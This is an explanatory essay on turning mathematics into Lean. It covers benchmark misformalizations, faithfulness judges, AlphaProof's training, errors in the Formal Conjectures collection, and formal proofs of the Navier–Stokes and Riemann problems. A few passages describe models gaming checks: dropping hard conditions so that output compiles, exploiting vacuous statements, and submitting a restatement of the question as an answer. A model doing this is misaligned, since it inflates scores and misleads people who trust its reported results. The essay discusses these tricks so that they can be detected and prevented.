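Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand. The English and Lean versions disagreed for more than half of them, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the original statements were impossible to prove because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Thirteen of those were among the 244 problems that researchers use for testing, so no prover could have scored above 94.7% with valid proofs. Ospanov and colleagues also published a Lean proof of every corrected statement, so all of them are provable.

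One corrected version stays close to the original and keeps the answers in the statements. The other restores the competition wording, so the prover must also choose from the multiple-choice options or find the answer itself.

The next experiment tested AI systems in a setting closer to a real olympiad. One model translates the English problem into Lean, a second proves the translated statement, and human experts check whether that statement matches the competition problem. The table shows results on the test problems for the best pair, Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2. In the last column, Goedel-V2 received the official Lean statement instead of a translation.

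| miniF2F version | Lean accepted a proof | The proof was also of the right problem | Prover given the Lean statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 82.0% |
| Corrected, answers included | 74.2% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Corrected, competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% | 72.5% |

More than a third of the accepted proofs on the original set were of problems the experts considered oversimplified, but very few were after the correction. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 40% to 70%, but the 40% seems to come from a different prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. With the same pair of models, the figure rises from 49.2% to 69.7%.

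The figures in the last column fell mainly because the corrected problems are harder. Goedel-V2 solved 42 of the 45 most heavily simplified test problems before the correction and 36 after it. It also solved 8 of the 13 impossible problems once they were corrected. The two groups the paper labels as simplified account for only ten of the 19 problems that Goedel-V2 lost overall, so either other corrections also mattered or the results varied between runs.

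The study also shows that an automatic judge can easily overrate a translator. A common way to check a translation is to have one language model translate the Lean back into English and another compare the result with the original. When a translator called Herald had one attempt per problem, this judge passed 49.6% of the original test problems and the experts passed 55.3%. With 128 attempts, the judge passed 97.5% and the experts 62.7%. Part of this gap comes from the counting, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, while the judge apparently could accept any of the 128. But the same problem occurs in practice, because anyone who keeps generating translations until the judge approves one will eventually get a bad one approved.

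### Translations that compile and translations that are right

Lean rejects badly formed statements, such as one that adds a number to a set. Translators can use the error messages to fix their output until it compiles (until Lean accepts it as well formed), but compiling is little evidence that the meaning is right. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the difference between compiling and being faithful on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59 translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

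Their translation agent used GPT-5.2 and could search for definitions and test its code in Lean. Its statements compiled for 87.2% of the problems but passed the faithfulness test for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the faithfulness test, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

One of the 54 concerned matrices. The textbook says that a non-empty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions, because Mathlib defines the inverse of the zero matrix as the zero matrix. That set doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The translation leaves out the textbook's unstated assumption that all the matrices have inverses. The reviewers gave this one 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

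Lean's error messages account for much of the gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, 45 of them faithful. With only Lean's messages, it produced 203 that compiled, 127 of them faithful. But a model can get rid of an error by removing the condition that caused it, and nearly half of the extra translations that compiled failed the faithfulness test.

Newer models do much better. With no tools and one attempt per statement, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2 approved translations of 83.3% of the statements for each model, compared with 20.7% for its own translations under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real errors in only 4, though Claude Opus 5.5 was checking some of its own work.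 Most of the other rejections were mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some of the textbook statements were faulty. Nobody reviewed the approved translations, so the newer models' true error rates are unknown. The models may also have seen the public textbooks in training.

Zhang and colleagues explain why a judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Let $e$ be the share of translations that are wrong, $f$ the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that point to a real error is

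$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If $f$ and $m$ are both 10%, 79% of alarms are correct when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% of translations are wrong. Checking the false alarms takes up reviewers' time.

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap on the 1,966 exercises of a standard graduate algebra textbook. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, produced at least one statement that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises, while Claude Opus 4.7 judged 51.2% of its files faithful. The team is building a reliable set by having at least two mathematicians check each exercise, and has finished 430. They found checking harder than translating. Nobody is proving the theorems at that stage, so false or trivial statements are easy to miss. Lean statements of open research problems have the same difficulty.

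### Why a wrong translation can still be good practice

Training needs far more problems than people can translate by hand. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned mostly from machine translations. A version of the language model Gemini turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. Its first translation was correct for 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam competition for US undergraduates, but for only a third of the IMO combinatorics problems. Even if most of the training problems were easier than these, millions of the statements must have been wrong.

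Hubert and colleagues argue that each formal statement is a useful exercise "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem. The sorting program that returned an empty list was a bad answer because somebody wanted a sorted list, but nobody needs the theorems that AlphaProof proves in training. Their argument makes sense because DeepMind wants a model that is good at proving things, and Lean checks a proof correctly whether or not the theorem matches the original English problem, which the prover doesn't see.

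False statements are useful too, because AlphaProof randomly sets its prover to either prove or disprove a statement. The prover could correctly disprove FormalMath's claim about M and N, for example, by showing that 2 is in M but not in N. No prover could score on that statement in a benchmark that asks only for proofs. AlphaProof doesn't return to statements it has disproved, and it gives lower priority to those it always or never solves. Failed attempts don't enter the training data.

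AlphaProof also trains on deliberately altered problems. When it can't solve a problem, another model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on these before trying the original again. This raised its score on past IMO problems (excluding geometry) from 43.7% to 58.3%, which shows that a prover can learn from theorems that differ from the one people want proved. Accidental mistranslations may not help as much, since these variants were all written to help with one particular problem.

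Vacuous and trivial statements are poor training problems. A prover can solve CombiBench's faulty period problem by noticing the contradiction, without learning any combinatorics. AlphaProof's prioritization of problems limits this waste, because problems it solves every time soon come up less often. Under GRPO, a problem that all the sampled answers solve has no effect. But if only one answer finds the contradiction, training makes the model more likely to look for contradictions. Although looking for contradictions is logically sound, on a benchmark with vacuous statements it raises a score that readers will take as evidence of mathematical ability.

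Test problems therefore need more care than training problems. DeepMind tested AlphaProof on problems that people had translated by hand and on a corrected version of miniF2F. For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three. Four of the five required finding an answer, which the experts didn't supply. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. It then proved the right answer for three of the four problems.

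The argument for training on unfaithful exercises also fails when the model writes the statement itself. If a developer rewards a translator whenever its output compiles, or whenever a prover can prove the result, dropping a difficult condition will often raise the reward. DeepMind instead used problems that experts had already translated into Lean, and kept a new translation only if a weak version of AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to the experts' version. Repeating this process produced about 70,000 training examples.

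The prover's weakness matters because any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a prover that can prove both from scratch can also prove them equivalent, even if they are unrelated. With a strong enough prover, "1 + 1 = 2" would pass as a translation of any theorem the prover could prove. A weak prover will usually succeed only if the two statements are close. When Zhang and colleagues compared translations, they guarded against unrelated matches more directly, by requiring a proof in each direction and checking that each proof used the statement it started from.

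## Formal Conjectures: stating open mathematical problems in Lean

People who translate competition problems into Lean can check their work against a known solution. If the Lean statement leaves out a necessary condition, the solution won't prove it. Open problems have no known solution, so this check isn't available. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of open problems stated in Lean, and has published counts of the mistakes its contributors found and fixed.

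The collection contains 7,559 statements, according to the paper *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are problems that mathematicians have already solved, and the rest are supporting statements such as textbook facts. Almost half of the statements come from the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing Erdős's problems for personal use in early 2023 and put the list on a website.

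AI developers use the open problems to test provers, since any proof of a correctly stated one is new mathematics. Mathematicians also use the collection to confirm results. In 2026 they announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry. Formal proofs confirmed both, as well as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The statements proved were already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the proofs.

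### Stating a problem without solving it

Writing a proof can expose errors in a statement, because some step fails if an assumption is missing, and the proof is suspiciously short if the assumptions contradict each other. An open problem has no known proof, so Lean checks only that the statement is well formed. The README for Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* calls stating problems without proofs "inherently challenging".

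One remedy is to state solved cases next to the open one. Firsching (2025), in *Discussion*, wrote on Lean's forum that these cases test the definitions. One example is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians know this is true up to size 664, so if a prover refuted one of those cases, the Lean definition would have to be wrong.

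Solved cases don't catch every mistake in a formal statement. In the same discussion, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described having Claude Sonnet 4 write the Bateman–Horn conjecture in Lean. This conjecture predicts how often a set of polynomials all give primes for the same n. Claude answered within about 15 seconds and Kontorovich edited the result, but other mathematicians then found two mistakes. The statement allowed constant polynomials, which make the predicted count wrong because they give a prime for every n or for none. Kontorovich joked that AlphaProof could have disproved that version.

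The other mistake was that the formula did not divide by the degrees of the polynomials. For n² + 1, which has degree 2, it predicted twice as many primes as it should. Mathematicians have proved only the case of a single polynomial of degree 1, where dividing by the degree changes nothing, so testing the formula on that case would not have revealed the error. Will Sawin, another mathematician, noticed the mistake.

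### Where 291 mistakes came from

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations by where the mistake enters. At the translation level, the English text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version doesn't match it. At the underspecified level, the English is accurate but leaves something unstated. At the source level, the English itself is wrong. The table shows the 291 cases that contributors have corrected.

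| Level | Type of mistake | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Semantic: misunderstanding Lean's types or operators | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a missing assumption | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | Unstated conventions | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting: the wording changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5% |
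| Source | Mathematical: the original was wrong | 1 | 0.3% |

Many, but not all, of the semantic mistakes involve Lean's arithmetic conventions. One definition was meant to cover polynomials with only odd coefficients, such as x² + x + 1, but it required coefficient i to be odd for every natural number i. In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true.

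The largest group, misrepresentation, includes mistakes in the order of "for every" and "there is". Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for every k of at least 4, there is a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) that needs k colours and has certain other properties. The Lean version fixed the set of points before k, so it included sets of only three points, for which no such graph exists whatever the answer to Erdős's question.

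One problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green relies on an unstated convention. The question is whether any two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least $N^{0.49}$ members, must contain a pair of numbers, one from each set, whose sum is composite (not prime). Taken literally, the answer is no, because for N = 1 both sets are {1}, which is large enough, and the only sum is 2, a prime. Green meant large N, as a number theorist would assume, and the corrected Lean version includes this condition.

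The error in Problem 918 was in the source. In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal asked about an infinite graph in which every part of a certain size needs at most countably many colours. (A countable collection can be listed as first, second, third and so on.) Erdős's 1969 version omitted "at most", so every part had to need infinitely many colours. If a part may leave out lines, it can leave out all of them and need only one colour, so no graph has the property and the answer is trivially no. AlphaProof found a trivial solution even when the parts must keep all their lines.

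Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%, but these are only the mistakes people found. A Lean expert can correct a wrong bracket without knowing the subject, but finding an error in the source may require reading a paper from the 1960s. Source errors could therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes not yet found.

### Problem 978: one question, four versions

A number is m-power-free if it is not divisible by $p^m$ for any prime p. For example, 12 is not 2-power-free, because 4 divides it. Let f be a polynomial of degree k that has integer coefficients and does not factor. Erdős proved that f(n) is (k−1)-power-free for infinitely many n, apart from possible exceptions when k is a power of 2. Problem 978 asks whether f(n) is also (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n. Attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions, and the wording changed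 several times.

Two polynomials show why. The first, n³ + 2, has degree 3, so the question is whether it is 1-power-free for infinitely many n. That means having no prime factor, which is true only of 1 and −1. Since n³ + 2 is at least 3 for every positive n, the answer is trivially no.

The other is

$$f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.$$

Five consecutive numbers include two consecutive even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Every value of f is therefore a multiple of 8, or 2³, and never 3-power-free. Its degree is 5, so k−2 is 3 and the answer is no again. (The polynomial does not factor, because modulo 5 it becomes $n^5 - n + 3$, which has no factors.)

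The table compares a January 2026 copy of the website's text, primereboot's *Problem #978*, the March and May versions of the Lean file, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, and the wording in *Formal Conjectures*.

| Version | Degrees allowed | Condition on repeated factors | Trivial counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, January 2026 | Above 2, not a power of 2 | None | Both polynomials |
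| Lean, March 2026 | Above 2 | No $p^{k-1}$ divides every value | Both polynomials |
| Lean, May 2026 | Above 3, not a power of 2 | No $p^{k-1}$ divides every value | The polynomial of degree 5 |
| *Formal Conjectures* | Above 3, not a power of 2 | No $p^{k-2}$ divides every value | Neither |

The May version was still false because its condition had the wrong exponent. For the polynomial of degree 5, the condition rules out a fourth power that divides every value, but 2³ divides every value, so none is cube-free. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* from May has the same exponent in a variant for degrees of at least 9, which it lists as a theorem that Browning proved in 2011. That variant fails at degree 9. The product of nine consecutive numbers is always a multiple of $2^7$, so adding a suitable multiple of $2^7$ gives a polynomial whose values are never 7-power-free. Trying to formalize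 Browning's proof would have revealed the error.

The final wording also excludes more polynomials than it needs to. It leaves out the website's own example, $n^4 + 2$, because its degree, 4, is a power of 2. The collection therefore lists that example as a separate question.

### Problems 124 and 728: what Erdős meant

The numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1 begin 1, 3, 4, 9. In base 4 they begin 1, 4, 5, 16, and in base 7 they begin 1, 7, 8, 49. Mathematicians proved in 1996 that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most one number from each of these three lists. Problem 124 asks whether this works for any set of bases $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, with

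$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1.$$

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is exactly 1.

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved that the answer is yes, working from the statement in Formal Conjectures. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on Lean's forum whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem would first have to confirm the statement, and that the proof was very short.

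The statement mistakenly included an extra assumption. Aristotle's proof didn't use this assumption, so it also proves the theorem without it. Anyone can confirm this by deleting the assumption and running the kernel again. If the proof had relied on the assumption, Aristotle would have answered only part of the question.

It was less clear which question Erdős had meant to ask. Bloom explained on the forum that there are two versions, the harder of which comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with Burr, Graham and Li. As Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states it, the last k digits of each number must also be 0, for some fixed k of at least 1. This version needs bases with no common factor, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even. The easier version, without the requirement on the last digits, appeared under Erdős's name alone in two problem collections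 in 1997, the year after he died. Bloom thought that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the harder problem, but called this pure speculation.

The published wording of Problem 728 was definitely wrong, and this is the only case that *Formal Conjectures* counts as a mathematical error in the source. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where a and b are both larger than εn and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. The website gave no upper limit on a + b, which allowed a trivial solution that nobody would have intended. If ε is below 1 and a = b = n, both products are $n!\,n!$, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large.

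The corrected version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* also requires a + b to exceed n by less than C′ log n, for a second constant C′, and ε to be small. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, produced a proof, which Sothanaphan (2026) wrote out in ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Sothanaphan calls the problem the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. Google DeepMind's note more cautiously describes the proof as answering the question "in the spirit it was intended".

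### Provers as auditors

Contributors are supposed to add small facts that ought to be true about each new definition and prove them in Lean. The collection has 2,144 of these test statements, and 98% of them have proofs. A test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients. But these tests check only definitions, so they can't show that Green's question is about large N.

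People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, with language models helping them compare the Lean text with its source. AlphaProof also runs on new submissions, and provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the whole collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a simpler form of this check by searching for small counterexamples to competition problems.

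When a prover settles an open problem, the formal statement may well be wrong, because mistakes tend to make problems easier. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 open statements are wrong, and that a prover settles half of those and 2.5% of the correct ones. The 2.5% is roughly the success rate in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), where Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. The prover would then settle 50 wrong statements and about 22 correct ones, so 69% of the statements it settled would be wrong. This matches the maintainers' experience that when they inspect proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations.

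A prover's success becomes weaker evidence of a mistake in the statement as provers improve. If the same prover settled 20% of the correct statements, only 22% of its successes would come from incorrect ones. A person can still read the proof, which often shows what went wrong. For Green's question, a disproof that uses N = 1 shows which condition is missing. A short proof is not conclusive evidence of a mistake, however. James Hanson pointed out in the discussion of Problem 124 that no theorem rules out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

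Other projects use provers in similar ways. *FaithformBench* (2026) has a prover attempt both a translated statement and its negation, and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags a statement if the problem has a single correct answer but a prover can prove two different ones. It flagged 1.8% of statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of those written by smaller open-weight models.

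An inconclusive result is little evidence of whether a statement is right. A prover would probably have failed on both the correct Bateman–Horn statement and the one with the missing division. *OEIS Open* (2026) adds that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, so neither it nor its negation has a proof. The paper also describes conjectures about integer sequences as safer than most, because they involve only whole numbers and elementary operations instead of long chains of Mathlib definitions.

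### The audit, the score and the reward

Google DeepMind froze some sets of 100 statements so that results stay comparable over time. It then audited one set, drawn at random from the statements that are not open problems. Half are solved research problems, and the rest are tests and other supporting facts. The audit found 14 unfaithful statements, which Google DeepMind treats as a minimum.

| Fault | Statements | Effect on a prover's score |
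|---|---|---|
| Slightly shifted meaning, at least as hard | 7 | Little |
| Impossible to prove | 4 | No prover can score above 96% |
| Weaker than intended | 3 | Up to 3 points too high |

*Formal Conjectures* reports a best score of 68% on this set, from Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean's tools. AlphaProof Nexus scored 66%. The maintainers conclude that the faults have little effect on these scores. That is reasonable when comparing 68% with the 22% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without tools, but weak statements alone could explain a two-point gap.

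The same faults would matter far more on open problems. Early runs on a frozen set of 100 open problems solved none. If three of those statements had been too weak, a prover could have scored 3% without discovering anything. People therefore inspect every proof of an open problem before they count it. Thirteen problems in the set have since received formal proofs, and it turned out that mathematicians had already settled three others. The maintainers never repair a frozen version, so they correct faulty statements only in the next one.

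Automatic training wouldn't include that inspection. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, which in a set of open problems would include nearly all the correctly stated ones. Much of the training signal would therefore come from misstated problems, and a rising reward would look like progress on open mathematics.

Problems that require an answer give a model another way to earn the reward. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In Lean, the solver fills in the answer and then proves it correct. The README warns that a solver can fill in a restatement of the question, such as "the smallest number of colours the plane needs", and prove it in one step. Lean accepts this, just as Dafny accepted the contract that copied the program. Fixing the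 answer's type prevents a related trick. Otherwise the solver could choose between fractions, where 1/2 × 2 is 1, and natural numbers, where it is 0.

A model that writes the statements can exploit a judge that is too lenient. *SemantEq* (2026) argues that a judge that is too strict also causes harm, because rejecting valid rewordings hinders the model.

The maintainers see the mistakes as useful, because fixing them makes the mathematics clearer. Bloom regularly changes the wording on the Erdős website after formalizers find a flaw in it. The Lean versions then need updating too. Lee (2025), in *Tracking update of Erdos problem website (and Erdos 975)*, noticed that one problem had changed from "for all n" to "for sufficiently large n" after a comment by Lee, and worried that Lean versions of other problems would also fall behind. Mistakes can also spread to other benchmarks. Epoch AI, a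 research group, took 50 of the 68 conjectures in one of its benchmarks from the collection, and had Bloom check the ones Epoch AI translated itself.

*Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that a statement may be wrong until somebody has a full proof. Reviewers and provers can remove the mistakes that make a problem easy or absurd. But a wrong statement that is about as hard as the right one, like the seven in the audit, can stay in the collection for years, and a prover that solves it will have solved a slightly different problem from the one intended.

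## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: short statements, enormous proofs

Someone who follows a short proof usually notices if it proves the wrong thing, but nobody can do that with a proof of 17 million lines. In late 2026, AI systems did much of the work on proofs that settled two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the other is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers. If Lean's checker works correctly, people can be sure that the formal theorems are true without reading the proofs, but they still have to read the few lines that state each theorem and the definitions behind those lines.

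### Four alternatives, two of them with a force

For a fluid with velocity $u$ and pressure $p$, which both vary with place and time, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The terms on the right are friction (whose strength depends on the viscosity $\nu$), the push from differences in pressure, and an outside force $f$, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup.

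In the official text of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Alternative | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | A space that repeats like wallpaper | None | The same |
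| C | All of space | Any smooth force, chosen by the solver | Some starting flow and force have no smooth solution for all time |
| D | A space that repeats like wallpaper | Any smooth force, chosen by the solver | The same |

In A and C, the starting flow must fade quickly with distance and the solution must have bounded energy. Fefferman offers the choice "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

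A and C could both be true. If some flow blows up without any force, A is false and C is true, because the force in C may be zero. But C could also be true only because of some carefully chosen nonzero force, and a proof that relied on such a force would leave A open.

A large AI system can try all four alternatives at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes giving A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. After about 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

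### Why many mathematicians wanted the unforced case

The fluid in OpenAI's proof starts at rest and moves only because a force acts on it. The force is smooth and acts only in a bounded region for a limited time, yet the fluid's speed grows without bound as time approaches 1.

Choosing the force gives a solver a lot of freedom. Rearranging the first equation gives

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p.$$

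Any incompressible flow solves the equations for some force, so a solver can design a flow that blows up at time 1 and calculate the force it needs. Usually that force blows up too, in which case the flow proves nothing. OpenAI explains that the hard part was making the enormous terms in the formula for the force cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Without an outside force, a solver can choose only the starting flow, and the equations determine the rest. This unforced case is the natural question about a fluid left to itself, and many mathematicians regard it as the real problem, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a solution on November 20, 2026. In their 79-page paper, written with a lot of help from AI, they argue that blowup can happen in this case.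 A day later, Faisal noted that they had not yet released a numerical calculation that the argument depends on. The mathematician Terence Tao reported the same month that the proof has a version a computer can check.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls that result stronger than OpenAI's. This is true in an exact sense, because unforced blowup in all of space proves statement C, with the force set to zero, and also disproves A. In a repeating space, unforced blowup proves D and disproves B.

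Whether OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem depends on three questions. Lean can settle whether the proof is valid. Anyone who can read both texts can judge whether the Lean statement matches Fefferman's. Mathematicians have to judge whether Fefferman's statement matches what people wanted to know, and they disagree. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", but people who wanted to know about a fluid with no external force had to wait until November.

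The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules refer to the official problem description, which includes statements C and D and plainly accepts a proof with a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that OpenAI would have claimed the prize if it had clearly met the criteria, but OpenAI gave no reason for not claiming it.

### Comparing the Lean file with the official text

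OpenAI proved the Lean versions of C and D already in Formal Conjectures, making only cosmetic changes to the statements. In May 2026, four months before the proof, the Formal Conjectures file, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, followed Fefferman's conditions closely and labeled most of them with his equation numbers.

A simple flow shows why the exact conditions in the problem statement matter. Let the whole fluid move in one direction at speed $t^2$, with pressure $-2t x_1$, where $x_1$ is the distance in that direction. This flow satisfies the equations, but it is physically unreasonable because the fluid starts at rest at time 0 and then speeds up forever with no outside force.

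In a repeating space, Fefferman's original conditions allowed this flow. They required the velocity to repeat, and a velocity that is the same everywhere does. An erratum now requires the pressure to repeat too, which $-2t x_1$ doesn't, and the Lean file includes this correction. (The errata contain a slip of their own, since they list a correction to equation 12 under the number 10.)

In all of space, the energy limit excludes the flow, because an infinite amount of moving fluid has infinite energy. But Mathlib defines an integral to be 0 when its true value is infinite, so in Lean the flow's energy would be 0 and would satisfy the limit. The file avoids this by also requiring the velocity to be square-integrable, which means the energy is finite.

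Two other details are harmless. Lean's formula for $\nabla\cdot u$ returns 0 wherever the flow isn't differentiable, so a jagged flow could count as incompressible, but the file separately requires smoothness. Proving the result for one viscosity is enough, although Fefferman's phrase "Take ν > 0" could be read either way, because changing the unit of time turns a solution for one viscosity into a solution for any other. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean proofs, covers every positive viscosity anyway.

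If the definition of a solution mistakenly lets in too many flows, A and B become easier to prove and C and D harder. If it is so strict that no flow meets it, the "no solution exists" claim in C and D becomes trivially true. A fluid at rest with zero pressure and no force meets every condition in the file, so the conditions don't contradict each other.

A definition could pass that test and still be slightly too strict. OpenAI's written proof protects better against this error, because it constructs a flow whose speed becomes unbounded while its energy stays bounded, which is a breakdown under any sensible definition.

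### The Riemann hypothesis in two lines

The Riemann zeta function starts as a sum,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which has a finite value when $s$ is a complex number with real part greater than 1. There is exactly one way to extend it to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the primes stray from their average distribution.

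Mathlib defines the hypothesis like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every", and `ℂ` is the set of complex numbers. Three conditions on `s` follow, each in its own brackets. The first is that zeta is zero at `s`. The second is that `s` is not one of the trivial zeros, which are −2, −4, −6 and so on. These are written as `-2 * (n + 1)` because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. The third is that `s` is not 1. The conclusion is that the real part of `s` is 1/2.

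At $s=1$ the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so zeta has no value there. But a Lean function must return a value for every input. If `riemannZeta 1` were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the hypothesis would be false because of a convention. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes this case.

In fact, Mathlib's value at 1 is nonzero. The library's formula for zeta contains a term $1/(1-s)$, which Lean evaluates as 0 at $s=1$, leaving $(\gamma - \log 4\pi)/2$, or about −0.98, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. So the condition could be dropped without changing whether the statement is true, but including it saves readers from having to work this out.

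The point 0 is riskier, and it doesn't appear in the two lines. Mathlib calculates zeta by dividing by a factor that has no value at 0. Lean's conventions set both this factor and the quotient to 0 there, so the definition of `riemannZeta` sets the correct value, −1/2, by hand. Without this special case, 0 would be a zero with real part 0, and the formal hypothesis would be false. At −2, −4 and the other trivial zeros, the same conventions happen to give the right answer.

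Readers can check the definition of `riemannZeta` without going through its formulas. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum wherever the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, a point the hypothesis excludes.

The library's developers have also used these definitions to prove other theorems, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report that proof, along with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have interfered with the proof.

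### Seventeen million lines in a day

On the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no ordinary mathematical paper. Alpöge admitted not having mastered all the mathematics involved.

A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's definition, and that several separate proof checkers accepted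 the proof.

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is true of the proof of the formal theorem, but the comparison tools showed only that this theorem was the same as Mathlib's. Somebody still had to compare Mathlib's definition with Riemann's conjecture.

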